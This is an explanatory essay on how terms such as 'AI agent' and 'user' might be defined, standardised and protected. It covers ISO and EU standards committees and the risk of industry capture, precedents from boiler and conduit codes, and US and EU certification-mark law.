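In Europe, a seller can choose between official definitions. Standards bodies in 34 countries must adopt ISO/IEC 22989 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, according to the edition published by Slovenia's standards body (SIST's *Information technology* (2026)). Most of those countries are also in the EU, where the AI Act's narrower definition applies.

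### The wait for "generative AI"

ISO and IEC published the vocabulary in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They issued a corrected version in December 2025 but did not change the definitions of "AI system" and "AI agent".

The newer terms are in ISO/IEC's draft amendment on generative AI, *Information technology* (2025), which defines a generative AI system as one whose techniques and models "aim to generate new content". New content includes existing information put into new words, so a tool that only summarises documents qualifies. The draft describes a large language model as having "a large number of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model, but sets no minimum. That description is fine for explaining the term to a newcomer, but a certifier could not use it to reject an applicant.

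The amendment has also been slow. In April 2024 the responsible subcommittee gave it a 36-month timetable ending with publication on 26 October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024)). The subcommittee also supported a request to make the text free to read. The work at first ran ahead of schedule, and the enquiry vote ran from August to November 2025. But in June 2026, seven months after the vote closed, ISO's project list still showed the amendment at the enquiry stage. The European listing gives a publication date of 17 March 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT appeared.

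According to the German standards body DIN (*Information technology*, 2025), work on a second amendment to the vocabulary began in October 2025. The amendment was still in preparation the following June, so a scheme owner who needs a usable definition of a new AI term this year will probably have to write one.

### Driving levels and visible advertisements

Other industries have turned vague terms into definitions people can apply. In 2014, SAE International, an engineers' association, published the standard J3016 to clarify terms such as "self-driving". The standard divides driving into parts and bases its definitions on who does each one, rather than on how clever the car is.

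At Level 0 the driver does all the continuous steering and speed control. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver still has to watch the road. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, and the driver must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system doesn't need the driver to take over, because it can bring the car to a safe state itself, but it works only within stated limits, such as a city or a type of weather. A Level 5 system can do the same without those limits.

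The levels are useful because they separate questions that the term "self-driving" combines. A car that keeps its lane and its distance on a motorway while the driver supervises is at Level 2, however smoothly it drives. The standard discourages the labels "autonomous" and "self-driving" altogether, but a maker can still use them for a Level 2 system, as Tesla did.

But under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE acknowledges that no complete set of tests could confirm that level. Two cars with nearly identical software could be at different levels because one maker tells the driver to watch the road and the other does not. A certifier could check the manual, the warnings and how the car behaves when nobody takes over, but it would partly be checking what the manufacturer says it intended. The levels also don't measure how safely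 a car drives.

The advertising industry's "viewable impression" is closer to a measurement. Web publishers used to charge for an impression whenever a server sent an advertisement, even if nobody scrolled down far enough to see it. In 2014 Google reported that 56% of the display advertisements it had measured never had a chance to be seen.

That year the Media Rating Council, an American industry body that audits audience measurement, set a threshold. At least half of a display advertisement's pixels must be in the visible part of the browser for at least one continuous second. Video needs two seconds. A common rectangular advertisement measures 300 by 250 pixels, or 75,000 in all, so at least 37,500 must be on screen. For advertisements of 242,500 pixels or more, 30% is enough. Software can check these conditions on every page without human judgment.

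Advertisers want people to notice their advertisements, but the Council's definition measures visibility as a proxy, because machines can measure it. A visible advertisement may be on a screen that nobody is looking at. Some buyers thought the threshold too low, and GroupM, then the world's largest buyer of advertising space, asked for all the pixels to be in view. A shared unit made such bargaining easier, since both sides could write a stricter number into a contract and measure it in the same way.

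### Who counts as a user

Advertisers had fought over a similar question a century earlier. Newspapers based their advertising rates on circulation, and many made up the figure. In 1914 American advertisers, agencies and publishers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations, now the Alliance for Audited Media, to define circulation and check it against publishers' records.

Publishers could inflate a count of printed copies by printing extra ones and throwing them away, so the Bureau concentrated on copies that people paid for. It then had to decide how much payment was enough. For decades a copy counted as paid only if the buyer had spent at least half of the normal price. The Bureau later relaxed this rule in stages until almost any payment qualified. Copies that hotels bought for their guests were harder to classify, because the hotel had paid for the newspaper but the guest had not asked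 for it. Reporting these copies separately let advertisers decide what they were worth.

In 2004 several large American papers, including Newsday and the Chicago Sun-Times, admitted that they had overstated their circulation despite regular audits. But a precise rule for counting circulation made it possible to show that the figures were false. No comparable rule exists for AI products, so a company that counts generously may not be violating any definition.

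OpenAI (2026) reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A month later, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, as PPC Land (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different lengths of time. If everyone who used Gemini in a month came back every week, it would have 1 billion weekly users. If each person used it in only one of the month's little over four weeks, it would average about 230 million. Gemini's weekly figure could be anywhere in that range, and OpenAI's total may also cover more than one product.

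Comparing Gemini's monthly users with the previous year's 650 million avoids mixing weekly and monthly counts. The comparison is valid only if Google counted users the same way both times.

A shared definition of "user" would have to settle at least these points:

- Whether a user is a person, an account or a device. Someone with a work account, a private account and a phone that isn't logged in could count three times.
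- What the user has to do to count, the same question that Meta's billion monthly users raised.
- The period, and whether the figure is an average or the best week of the year.
- Which products count. An assistant inside a messaging app resembles the newspaper in the hotel corridor, so it may need a line of its own.
- How to treat software. A program that sends a thousand questions a day through a developer's connection isn't a thousand users, and it may not even be one.
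- How to remove duplicates when one person uses several of the company's products.
- Which records an auditor can see. Only the company has the logs, as only the newspaper had its subscription lists.

The choice of action probably matters most, because it determines whether the count includes people who never meant to use the product. One workable rule would be to count an account once for each week in which its holder deliberately sent at least one request. This would leave out some real use, such as reading an unrequested summary with interest, just as the viewable impression leaves out someone who takes in an advertisement in half a second. But a company could apply the rule to its logs, and an auditor could repeat the count.

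### Drafting a definition of "AI agent"

Many firms now sell "AI agents", and ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. A thermostat fits this definition, because it senses the temperature of a room and turns on the heating to reach the temperature it is set to. A body that wanted to certify "AI agents" would need a narrower definition.

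Writing the definition would start with the mark's purpose. The mark might be for businesses that want to know whether a product can finish a multi-step job without an employee choosing each step. Researchers, or a regulator worried about harm, might want a different definition, but trying to serve all three groups with one definition makes it vague.

The drafters should then collect boundary cases before they settle the wording. The definition should exclude thermostats and a chatbot that runs one web search before answering. It should also exclude a script that files invoices by fixed rules, because a programmer chose its steps. It should include a coding tool that edits a program, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. A shopping assistant that finds a product, fills in the order and asks for approval before paying is a harder case. For this purpose, the definition should probably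 include it, since the buyer approves the result without choosing the steps.

A definition that fits these decisions, in the form ISO recommends, might be "an AI system in which a trained model chooses and carries out a series of actions in other software or equipment, using the result of each action to choose the next, to reach a goal that a person has given it". The wider class, "AI system", is loosely defined, but the definition narrows it mainly by requiring a trained model and a series of chosen actions.

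The threshold goes in a separate requirement. For example, the product might have to finish at least 80% of trials of the task named in the advertisement without anyone choosing or correcting a step. Requests for approval would be allowed, but the seller would have to report how often they occur. The 80% figure is a judgement, and a task that involves payments might need a higher one.

The required evidence includes enough trials to measure the success rate reliably. With ten trials, a product that succeeds 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting eight or more right. In the invented market with a fee of 20, that chance is high enough to attract firms with fakes. With 100 trials, the same product has about a 2% chance of getting 80 or more right, while one that succeeds 90% of the time almost always passes. A firm that could take the ten-trial test three times would have about a 75% chance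 of getting the 70% product through, so the certifier should count every attempt. It should also choose the trial tasks itself and keep a log of each step, to rule out a hidden worker making the choices.

Finally, the mark needs two version dates, one for the definition and one for the product. A seller can replace the model behind an online service overnight, and the old test results may no longer apply. The definition will also become outdated. SAE revised its driving levels three times in the seven years after they first appeared, and a definition of "AI agent" may need changing more often. A label such as "AI agent for invoices, 2026 definition" would at least let a buyer look up which rules the product met.

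The table compares this draft with a looser rule, the ISO/IEC definition, and a stricter one that requires the product to finish 99% of trials with no human involvement.

| Product | Loose rule | Draft rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | In | Out | Out |
| Script that files invoices by fixed rules | In | Out | Out |
| Chatbot that runs one web search | In | Out | Out |
| Coding tool that finishes 90% of trials | In | In | Out |
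| Shopping assistant that finishes 95% of trials but asks before paying | In | In | Out |

Every product qualifies under the loose rule, so buyers can't use the mark to tell them apart, and the coding tool's maker gains nothing from having built something better than a script. All five fail under the strict rule, so their makers would have little reason to apply and, as with "AI-powered", could go on using the words without the mark. The strict rule would also give the shopping assistant's maker a reason to remove the request for approval, even though many customers would want to keep it.

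## Choosing who writes the definition

A firm that sells scripts for filing invoices would favour the loosest of those definitions of "AI agent", the only one that covers its product. The maker of the coding tool would favour the draft rule, which covers its own product and excludes the script. Both could give respectable technical reasons. The wording of a standard therefore depends partly on who sits on the committee, where a seat can be expensive.

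### How influence enters a committee

A firm that wants a say in a European standard usually starts by paying a membership fee to a national standards body. It can then ask to join the national committee that follows the European work. The fee matters little to a multinational, and staff time costs far more. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that experts on the committee writing Europe's AI standards typically cover their own travel and hotel bills. One expert, from a non-profit organisation, waited nine months for access to the documents. National AI committees can have more than a hundred members, but an officer on one said that about 20 people really follow the work and at most five write the text.

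Firms that contribute early have an advantage. A working group often starts with no draft and an open call for contributions, so a firm that has an internal policy can submit it as the first draft. Everyone else then argues about changes to that text, and the closer the standard stays to the policy, the less the firm has to change to comply. This needn't involve bad faith, since a policy already in use may be the best draft available. But a first draft can carry assumptions that nobody thinks to question. International AI standards had long used a definition of risk that would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody challenged it until the European committee had to apply it to a law.

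A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has offices and send a delegate through each. Another expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make much the same point, and then realising that they all had the same line manager. At the drafting stage, the chair looks for general agreement rather than counting votes, and can mistake seven such delegates for a consensus.

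It is harder to tell whose interests consultants represent. At meetings of the European committee, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large firms hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the firms have no office. Outsiders can't confirm this, because the consultants' clients are secret.

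### A letter about boilers

Two American court cases show how far firms have gone to use a committee against a competitor. The first began at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit that writes safety codes for boilers. The codes are advisory, but many federal, state and local rules incorporate them. One part covered low-water cut-offs, which stop the burner before a boiler runs dry. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for cut-offs for decades. Then a small firm, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

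According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, was a vice president of a boiler insurer. The two men had dinner with other McDonnell & Miller officers. Hydrolevel's lawyer later told the Court that they mainly discussed how to get ASME to answer a routine-looking letter in a way that would hurt Hydrolevel.

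McDonnell & Miller's letter asked whether the code allowed a time delay. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, who prepared a reply suggesting that a device with a time delay was unsafe. Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, a case summary for law students, describes the reply as unofficial, but it went out on ASME letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. When Hydrolevel complained to ASME, James, who had become chairman by then, helped draft the society's answer.

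Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's owner and the insurer settled, and a jury awarded $3.3 million against ASME. An appeal court upheld ASME's liability but ordered a new trial on the amount. The Supreme Court upheld the liability in May 1982, by six votes to three, and ASME eventually paid $4.75 million. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that a standards body is liable under antitrust law for what its agents do with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably believe they are acting for it. ASME was liable even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The majority reasoned that the society was in the best position to stop people from abusing its reputation, and that liability would give it a reason to do so.

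Hardin's role casts doubt on the idea that insurers keep a scheme honest. His employer insured boilers and presumably wanted safe ones, but he still helped a manufacturer write the question he would then answer. A body that defines "AI agent" would need to control who answers questions about the definition, as well as who votes on it.

### A vote of 394 to 390

The second case was about conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that most American states and many cities adopt. The code already approved steel conduit, and Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the 1981 edition approve plastic too. One of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then went to the 1980 annual meeting, where any member could vote, and almost anyone could join by paying the fee.

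Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, met other steel firms and agreed to recruit people to vote down the plastic conduit proposal. They signed up 230 new members. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel firms spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390, and would have passed if five of the recruits had stayed at home.

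Indian Head appealed to the association's board. The board decided that Allied had got round the rules but had not broken any, and let the vote stand. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for sales it lost because buyers wanted conduit that the code approved. Antitrust law triples that amount. The award did not cover losses caused by governments adopting the code.

Allied argued that its conduct counted as lobbying because governments turn the code into law. American antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even when the motive is to harm a rival. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected Allied's argument by seven votes to two. The protection does not cover a firm that takes part in a private body's decision with others who stand to gain from excluding a competitor. A steel company may present evidence that plastic pipes are dangerous, but it may not pack the meeting with its own voters.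 Allied could therefore be liable even though it had followed all the association's rules.

These rulings help a company that loses sales because a standard excludes its product, though slowly. Hydrolevel waited 11 years from the letter to the Supreme Court's judgment, and Indian Head waited eight years from the vote. The rulings help buyers much less when a definition is too loose. If a committee of appliance makers agreed that any sensor counts as AI, competitors might not lose sales, and each buyer's loss would be too small to justify a lawsuit.

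### From committee draft to legal effect

In the European Union, a private standard can gain legal effect without any legislature voting on its text. The European Commission first asks one or more of three recognised bodies to write a standard for a particular law. For the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. It did not ask the third body, ETSI, where US and Chinese companies had reportedly become dominant. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

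When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law. If it passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. If a firm follows the standard, regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *draft standardisation request for the ai act* sets out this "presumption of conformity". A firm can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

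No standard for the AI Act had reached this stage by 12 February 2026, when the Commission answered questions about the process from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The work was already late in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed it up. A month later, according to the European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), the Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support. Under that proposal, a firm could have gained more time by slowing the committee down. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees had already suspected large technology firms of deliberate delay, though the group had no proof.

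### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part, then added others linked to the committee by posts, conference pages or similar sources. By January 2025 it had 143 names. Of these, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 in academia or think tanks and 13 in civil society. The published figures don't classify the other 29. People from corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the list.

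The Commission put the full membership at more than 200, so the list covers less than three quarters of it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to advertise their membership. That seems optimistic, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win business by mentioning a seat on the committee.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and only authorised users can open the platform that holds the full results. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory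 that industry was still in the majority.

The two counts could both be roughly right. If all 29 unclassified people worked for public authorities or other non-commercial organisations, the non-industry side would have 65 of the 143. If seven of the 24 consultants also ticked "independent" on the questionnaire, it would have 72, a majority. The dispute may therefore be largely about how to classify consultants.

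Neither count measures influence, because JTC 21's members do not have an equal say in decisions. Experts draft the text in working groups, but national delegations vote on it. EU law gives four organisations the right to take part on behalf of small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but none of them has a vote. National committees instruct the delegations, and according to Euronews (2025), corporations account for 56% of the experts on the committee in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee.

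There is also evidence that big technology firms don't always get their way. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations without a vote, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Large American firms pushed to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, but the committee agreed instead to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission later judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The argument delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year.

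### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for the expert groups that advise it on new laws. Under such rules, JTC 21 would have had to publish its minutes and its experts' employers, consultants would have had to name their clients, and the committee would have needed a better balance of interests. Anjinho (2025), the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September.

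The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical experts with industry experience, and that companies are also the main users of the standards. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude anyone who works for an AI system provider.

This is a good argument for having engineers from AI companies on the committee, since a group with no experience building hiring tools could easily write a test that no hiring tool can run. But it isn't a reason to keep the public from knowing who employs those engineers. The Commission's only comment on publishing the committee's membership was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce those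 sales much. The Commission was monitoring the process closely, but it admitted that it does not hold the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the European Commission's president that important questions about transparency remained. According to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the 2024 court ruling gave the public a right to see approved standards, but the judges did not decide whether that right extends to minutes and lists of participants.

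On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work before approving it and is trying to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The headline of the Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions the request but not the finding. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, so the employers and clients will stay secret unless the Commission or the standards bodies decide otherwise.

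The law behind the system may change, because the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards in October 2026. It aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and to let other standards organisations contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). More organisations could bring new expertise, but could also give firms more scope for forum shopping. The proposal is also meant to increase the representation of smaller companies, but their European association, SMEunited, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that it could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation.

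### Terms that one firm or a contract defines

A company can avoid committees by inventing a term and defining it alone. In May 2024 Microsoft introduced the "Copilot+ PC", a class of Windows computer with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, 256 gigabytes of storage and a neural processing unit (a part of the chip built for AI calculations) that can do at least 40 trillion operations per second. A laboratory can check in an afternoon whether a computer meets this definition, but no one can check a product against the ISO/IEC definition of an AI system that quickly.

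Microsoft also chose which hardware counted toward the threshold. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card could do AI calculations many times faster than the threshold required, but it didn't qualify without a neural processing unit. Microsoft may have had good technical reasons, since these units use less power than graphics cards and suit features that run all day. But it didn't have to persuade the makers of graphics cards. Its choice also determined which laptops could carry the name first. Only those with Qualcomm chips met the requirements at launch, and models with AMD and Intel chips followed later in the year.

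Buyers can at least see that "Copilot+ PC" is Microsoft's own product name. Letting one company write the definition would be more worrying for a term that other people already use, as with Meta and "open source".

OpenAI and Microsoft put a much vaguer term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), into a contract. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's original rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The news site The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits. That test is easier to apply, but profits depend as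 much on how well a company sells as on what its system can do.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. The announcement did not define AGI or explain who would choose the experts.

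The panel lost most of its importance within months. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments run to 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total. Despite having good lawyers and strong reasons to settle what AGI means, the companies had found it easier to agree on a date and a sum of money. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products until 2032, though no longer exclusively.

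### Do the safeguards work?

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies in the United States, sets the best-known limit on any one interest group. Its usual test is that no interest category should have a majority on the body that approves a standard, or more than a third of the members for a safety standard. A body that fails this test is expected to look for members from other groups.

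ANSI's rules don't apply to JTC 21, but the 143 names illustrate how such a test works. A group would need at least 72 of them for a majority and at least 48 to exceed a third.

| Who counts as one interest | Members | Share | Majority? | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google | 11 | 8% | No | No |
| All corporations | 54 | 38% | No | Yes |
| Corporations and consultancies | 78 | 55% | Yes | Yes |
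| Corporations, consultancies and everyone unclassified | 107 | 75% | Yes | Yes |

The stricter limit seems right because the AI Act deals with health and safety as well as fundamental rights. Corporations exceed it even without the consultants. If the committee kept all 78 people from corporations and consultancies, it would need 91 new members from elsewhere to reduce their share to a third, but only 13 to reduce it to half.

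The result depends heavily on how members are categorized. The 54 corporate members come from industries including telecoms and medical devices, and some of their employers may mostly buy AI rather than sell it. If 20 of the 54 counted as users, the remaining 34 would be 24% of the total and would pass both tests. The four American firms that worry critics most pass easily in every case. Because national delegations cast the votes in JTC 21, a balanced list of experts wouldn't guarantee a balanced vote. Allied Tube lost at the expert panel but won at the members' meeting, so a limit has to apply at every stage where people can change the outcome.

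Nobody can apply a balance rule properly without knowing who employs the members and, for consultants, who their clients are. Disclosure is also the easiest safeguard. A chair who knew that seven speakers had the same employer could treat them as one voice. JTC 21's code of conduct restricts such disclosure. When participants use information that is not in the official minutes, they may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission describes both limits on the rule, but Corporate Europe Observatory omits them when quoting it. Because the rule allows disclosure with consent, the committee could ask every expert for permission to publish their employer's name.

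Money helps public-interest groups to attend. The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards on every subject, not just AI. The consumer group gets €1.37 million of this and the trade unions €366,000. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding covers most of their costs, but that they still struggle with long procedures and with following the work in many countries at once. Funding doesn't give them a vote. It probably helps most at the drafting stage, when someone with the time to write a paragraph can get it into the text.

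After a committee drafts a standard, CEN and CENELEC let anyone comment on it, through the national bodies, before the final vote. Public comment is a good way to find mistakes, such as a test that gives different results in different laboratories. It is less likely to change a basic assumption, such as whose risks count, because by then the committee has built the rest of the standard on it.

Appeals failed both American companies. ASME let an interested party help answer Hydrolevel's complaint, and the fire association's board upheld a packed vote because it checked only whether anyone had broken a rule. Appeals are more useful if outsiders decide them and can consider whether the process was fair. The EU has a similar procedure for harmonised standards. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw a standard's legal effect.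 But they can object only after publication, and a consumer group would first have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act.

Some decisions may not belong in such a committee. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the Commission's scrutiny board should check that proposed laws of this kind do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. On that view, engineers could decide how to measure a hiring tool's error rate for different groups of applicants, but legislators would decide how large a difference the law allows.

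## Securing legal control of a term

A standards body can publish a definition of "AI agent", but a firm selling scripts that process invoices can ignore the definition and still call its scripts AI agents. The body usually needs a trademark to sue the firm in its own name. It can get one for a distinctive name or logo, but seldom for a term already in common use.

### What a certification mark adds

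A certification mark shows that a product meets a standard, whoever made it, while an ordinary trademark identifies the company behind the product. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Certification mark applications* gives the example of a dishwasher that carries both. The LG logo identifies the brand, and the Energy Star logo shows that the Environmental Protection Agency, which doesn't make dishwashers, has certified that the dishwasher meets its energy efficiency standard. An owner can't register the same mark as both a trademark and a certification mark for the same goods, because that would confuse buyers.

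A company can generally refuse to let anyone else use its trademark, but the owner of a certification mark has to let everyone who meets the standard use the mark. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer, 2017) compares this requirement to compulsory licensing. A body that wants more freedom can use an ordinary trademark and set conditions by contract, as MLCommons does with the name of its MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware.

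To register a certification mark in the United States, the applicant must state what the mark certifies, file a copy of the standard, and show the mark in use on a certified product or service. The owner of a new scheme can apply before certifying anything, but the Patent and Trademark Office won't register the mark until certified products or services are on sale.

### How an owner can lose a US mark

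Most American trademark registrations become harder to attack after five years. Certification marks have an extra weakness. Anyone who expects a registration to harm them can ask the Patent and Trademark Office to cancel it at any time, on any of four grounds listed in the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*:

- The owner doesn't control how others use the mark, or has no legitimate means of doing so.
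- The owner produces or markets goods or services that carry the mark. It may still advertise the scheme and the products that pass.
- The owner lets people use the mark for something other than certification.
- The owner discriminates by refusing a certificate to someone who meets the standard.

The Federal Trade Commission can also ask for cancellation, without paying a fee. A company sued for misusing the mark can raise any of these grounds in its defence, according to the law firm Finnegan, so a careless owner that sues could lose its mark.

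The owner of a certification mark can't sell the goods it certifies. This rules out some obvious candidates, such as Microsoft for "Copilot+ PC", because Microsoft sells those PCs itself. But the ban does little to prevent capture by industry, because it applies only to the registered owner. An association whose members all sell AI products can probably own a mark if it sells none itself.

Courts have been fairly relaxed about control. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc.* (1990). Midwest made plastic fittings for electrical conduit and used UL's mark on them. It asked to cancel two UL marks, partly because a competitor had sold pipes with counterfeit UL marks. It also produced tests in which UL-marked fittings broke on impact.

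The court rejected the request. It held that an owner must take reasonable steps to keep the public from being misled, and that absolute control would be impracticable. UL's roughly 500 inspectors made some 438,000 inspections in 38,900 factories in 1987, or about 11 per factory, but UL also issued more than nine billion labels that year, or over 20,000 per inspection. When UL learned of the counterfeits, its own staff began inspecting all of that competitor's pipes instead of a sample. The court gave the impact tests little weight because Midwest's expert had ignored the fittings' age and exposure to sunlight, both of which make the plastic brittle.

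Midwest had also argued that UL wasn't certifying anything, because its contracts described the mark as the manufacturer's own declaration that a product complied. The court saw no breach in that either. In its registrations, UL promised only that representative samples met its standards, and manufacturers could apply the labels themselves. The law doesn't require UL to correct buyers who mistakenly assume that it has tested the particular item they are buying.

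A mark owner who checks nothing is in a weaker position. Fromer cites a "Made in USA" mark that businesses received without anyone checking where they made their goods. For an online AI service, reasonable control would probably have to include retesting after a change of model, since monthly office inspections would reveal very little.

The duty to certify everyone who qualifies can also be weaker than it sounds. Alaska's agriculture division owns the mark "Alaska Grown" but withholds it from cannabis grown in the state. Rubin (2019), in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, reports that the division does this because it might lose federal funding. In Fromer's examples, a kosher certifier withheld its certificate until a New York restaurant changed its name, and a watchmaker in Switzerland couldn't call its watches "Swiss made" because some of their value came from abroad.

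Fromer argues that this happens because American law lets owners keep their standards vague and change them without supervision. A vague standard makes it hard to prove that a rejected firm qualified, and an owner with a precise standard can rewrite it to keep a firm out. For example, an owner could raise the pass mark for "AI agent" from 80% to 90% the week before a newcomer applied, reject the newcomer for meeting only the old mark, and truthfully say that it had treated everyone alike. Fromer proposes that owners publish their standards and the reasons for their decisions, let affected firms comment on changes, and submit to random audits.

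### The European rules

The European Union has offered its own certification marks since October 2017, according to the law firm Fross Zelnick. They can certify material, method of manufacture, quality, accuracy and other characteristics, but not geographical origin, so "Alaska Grown" wouldn't qualify. The EU's limit on trading by a mark's owner is broader than the American one. IPPT's *Article 83* bars the owner from the business of supplying the kind of goods or services it certifies, even if it never puts the mark on its own goods or services. A company that sells AI models therefore couldn't own an EU certification mark for AI models.

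European applicants also have to explain more at the start, because they must file regulations of use within two months of applying. These must cover who may use the mark, how its owner will test products and supervise users, and what happens to users who break the rules. Guidance from the EU trademark office (EUIPO), *Regulations of Use (RoU)*, calls for the methods and frequency of testing, the testers' qualifications and the events that trigger extra checks. Testing random samples is enough, and the owner can hire outside testers. The rules may not discriminate between firms without good reason.

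An owner who wants to change these regulations must submit the new version, which takes effect only once the office has entered the change in the register. This partly addresses Fromer's complaint about unsupervised redefinition. It also adds a step for an AI scheme that expects to revise its definition every year.

Under European Union (2015), the owner of an EU certification mark can lose the mark by starting to trade in the goods it certifies or by failing to take reasonable steps against misuse. If the original regulations governing the mark's use were defective, the owner can save the registration by amending them.

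Ordinary European trademarks carry no such duty to supervise. In *WF Gozze Frottierweberei v Verein Bremer Baumwollborse* (2017), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a cotton association that licensed its trademark, a drawing of a cotton flower, to textile makers. The court held that the mark was not invalid merely because the association failed to check the quality of its licensees' goods. But it also held that using an ordinary mark only as a quality label isn't genuine use, and an owner can lose a mark for lack of genuine use. A body that wants to vouch for other firms' products in the EU is therefore safer with a certification mark, despite the extra duties.

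### Why a plain description is hard to own

Trademark lawyers rank names by how little they reveal about the product. *"Open Source" Is Nobody's Property* (Mitchell, 2020), a lawyer's blog post, explains the scale. Invented words such as Kodak are the easiest to protect, followed by real words with no connection to the product, such as Apple for computers, and then words that hint at a quality, such as Greyhound for buses. Plain descriptions rank near the bottom because competitors need them to describe their own goods. An owner can protect a description only by proving that the public has come to associate it with a single source. Nobody can own a generic term, which names a whole category of product.

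Certifiers have trouble securing exclusive rights to a name more often than other businesses do, because the obvious name for a certification mark describes what it certifies. *Certification Mark Pitfalls* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) reviews recent American cases. In one, a conservation group applied to register "Certified Gorilla Friendly" with a drawing, for farms and tour operators that follow its rules. The group argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that nobody else used it. The Patent and Trademark Office's appeal board replied that buyers would understand the phrase immediately, and that even the first user of a description can't monopolize it. The group could register the whole design only if it gave up any exclusive claim to the words.

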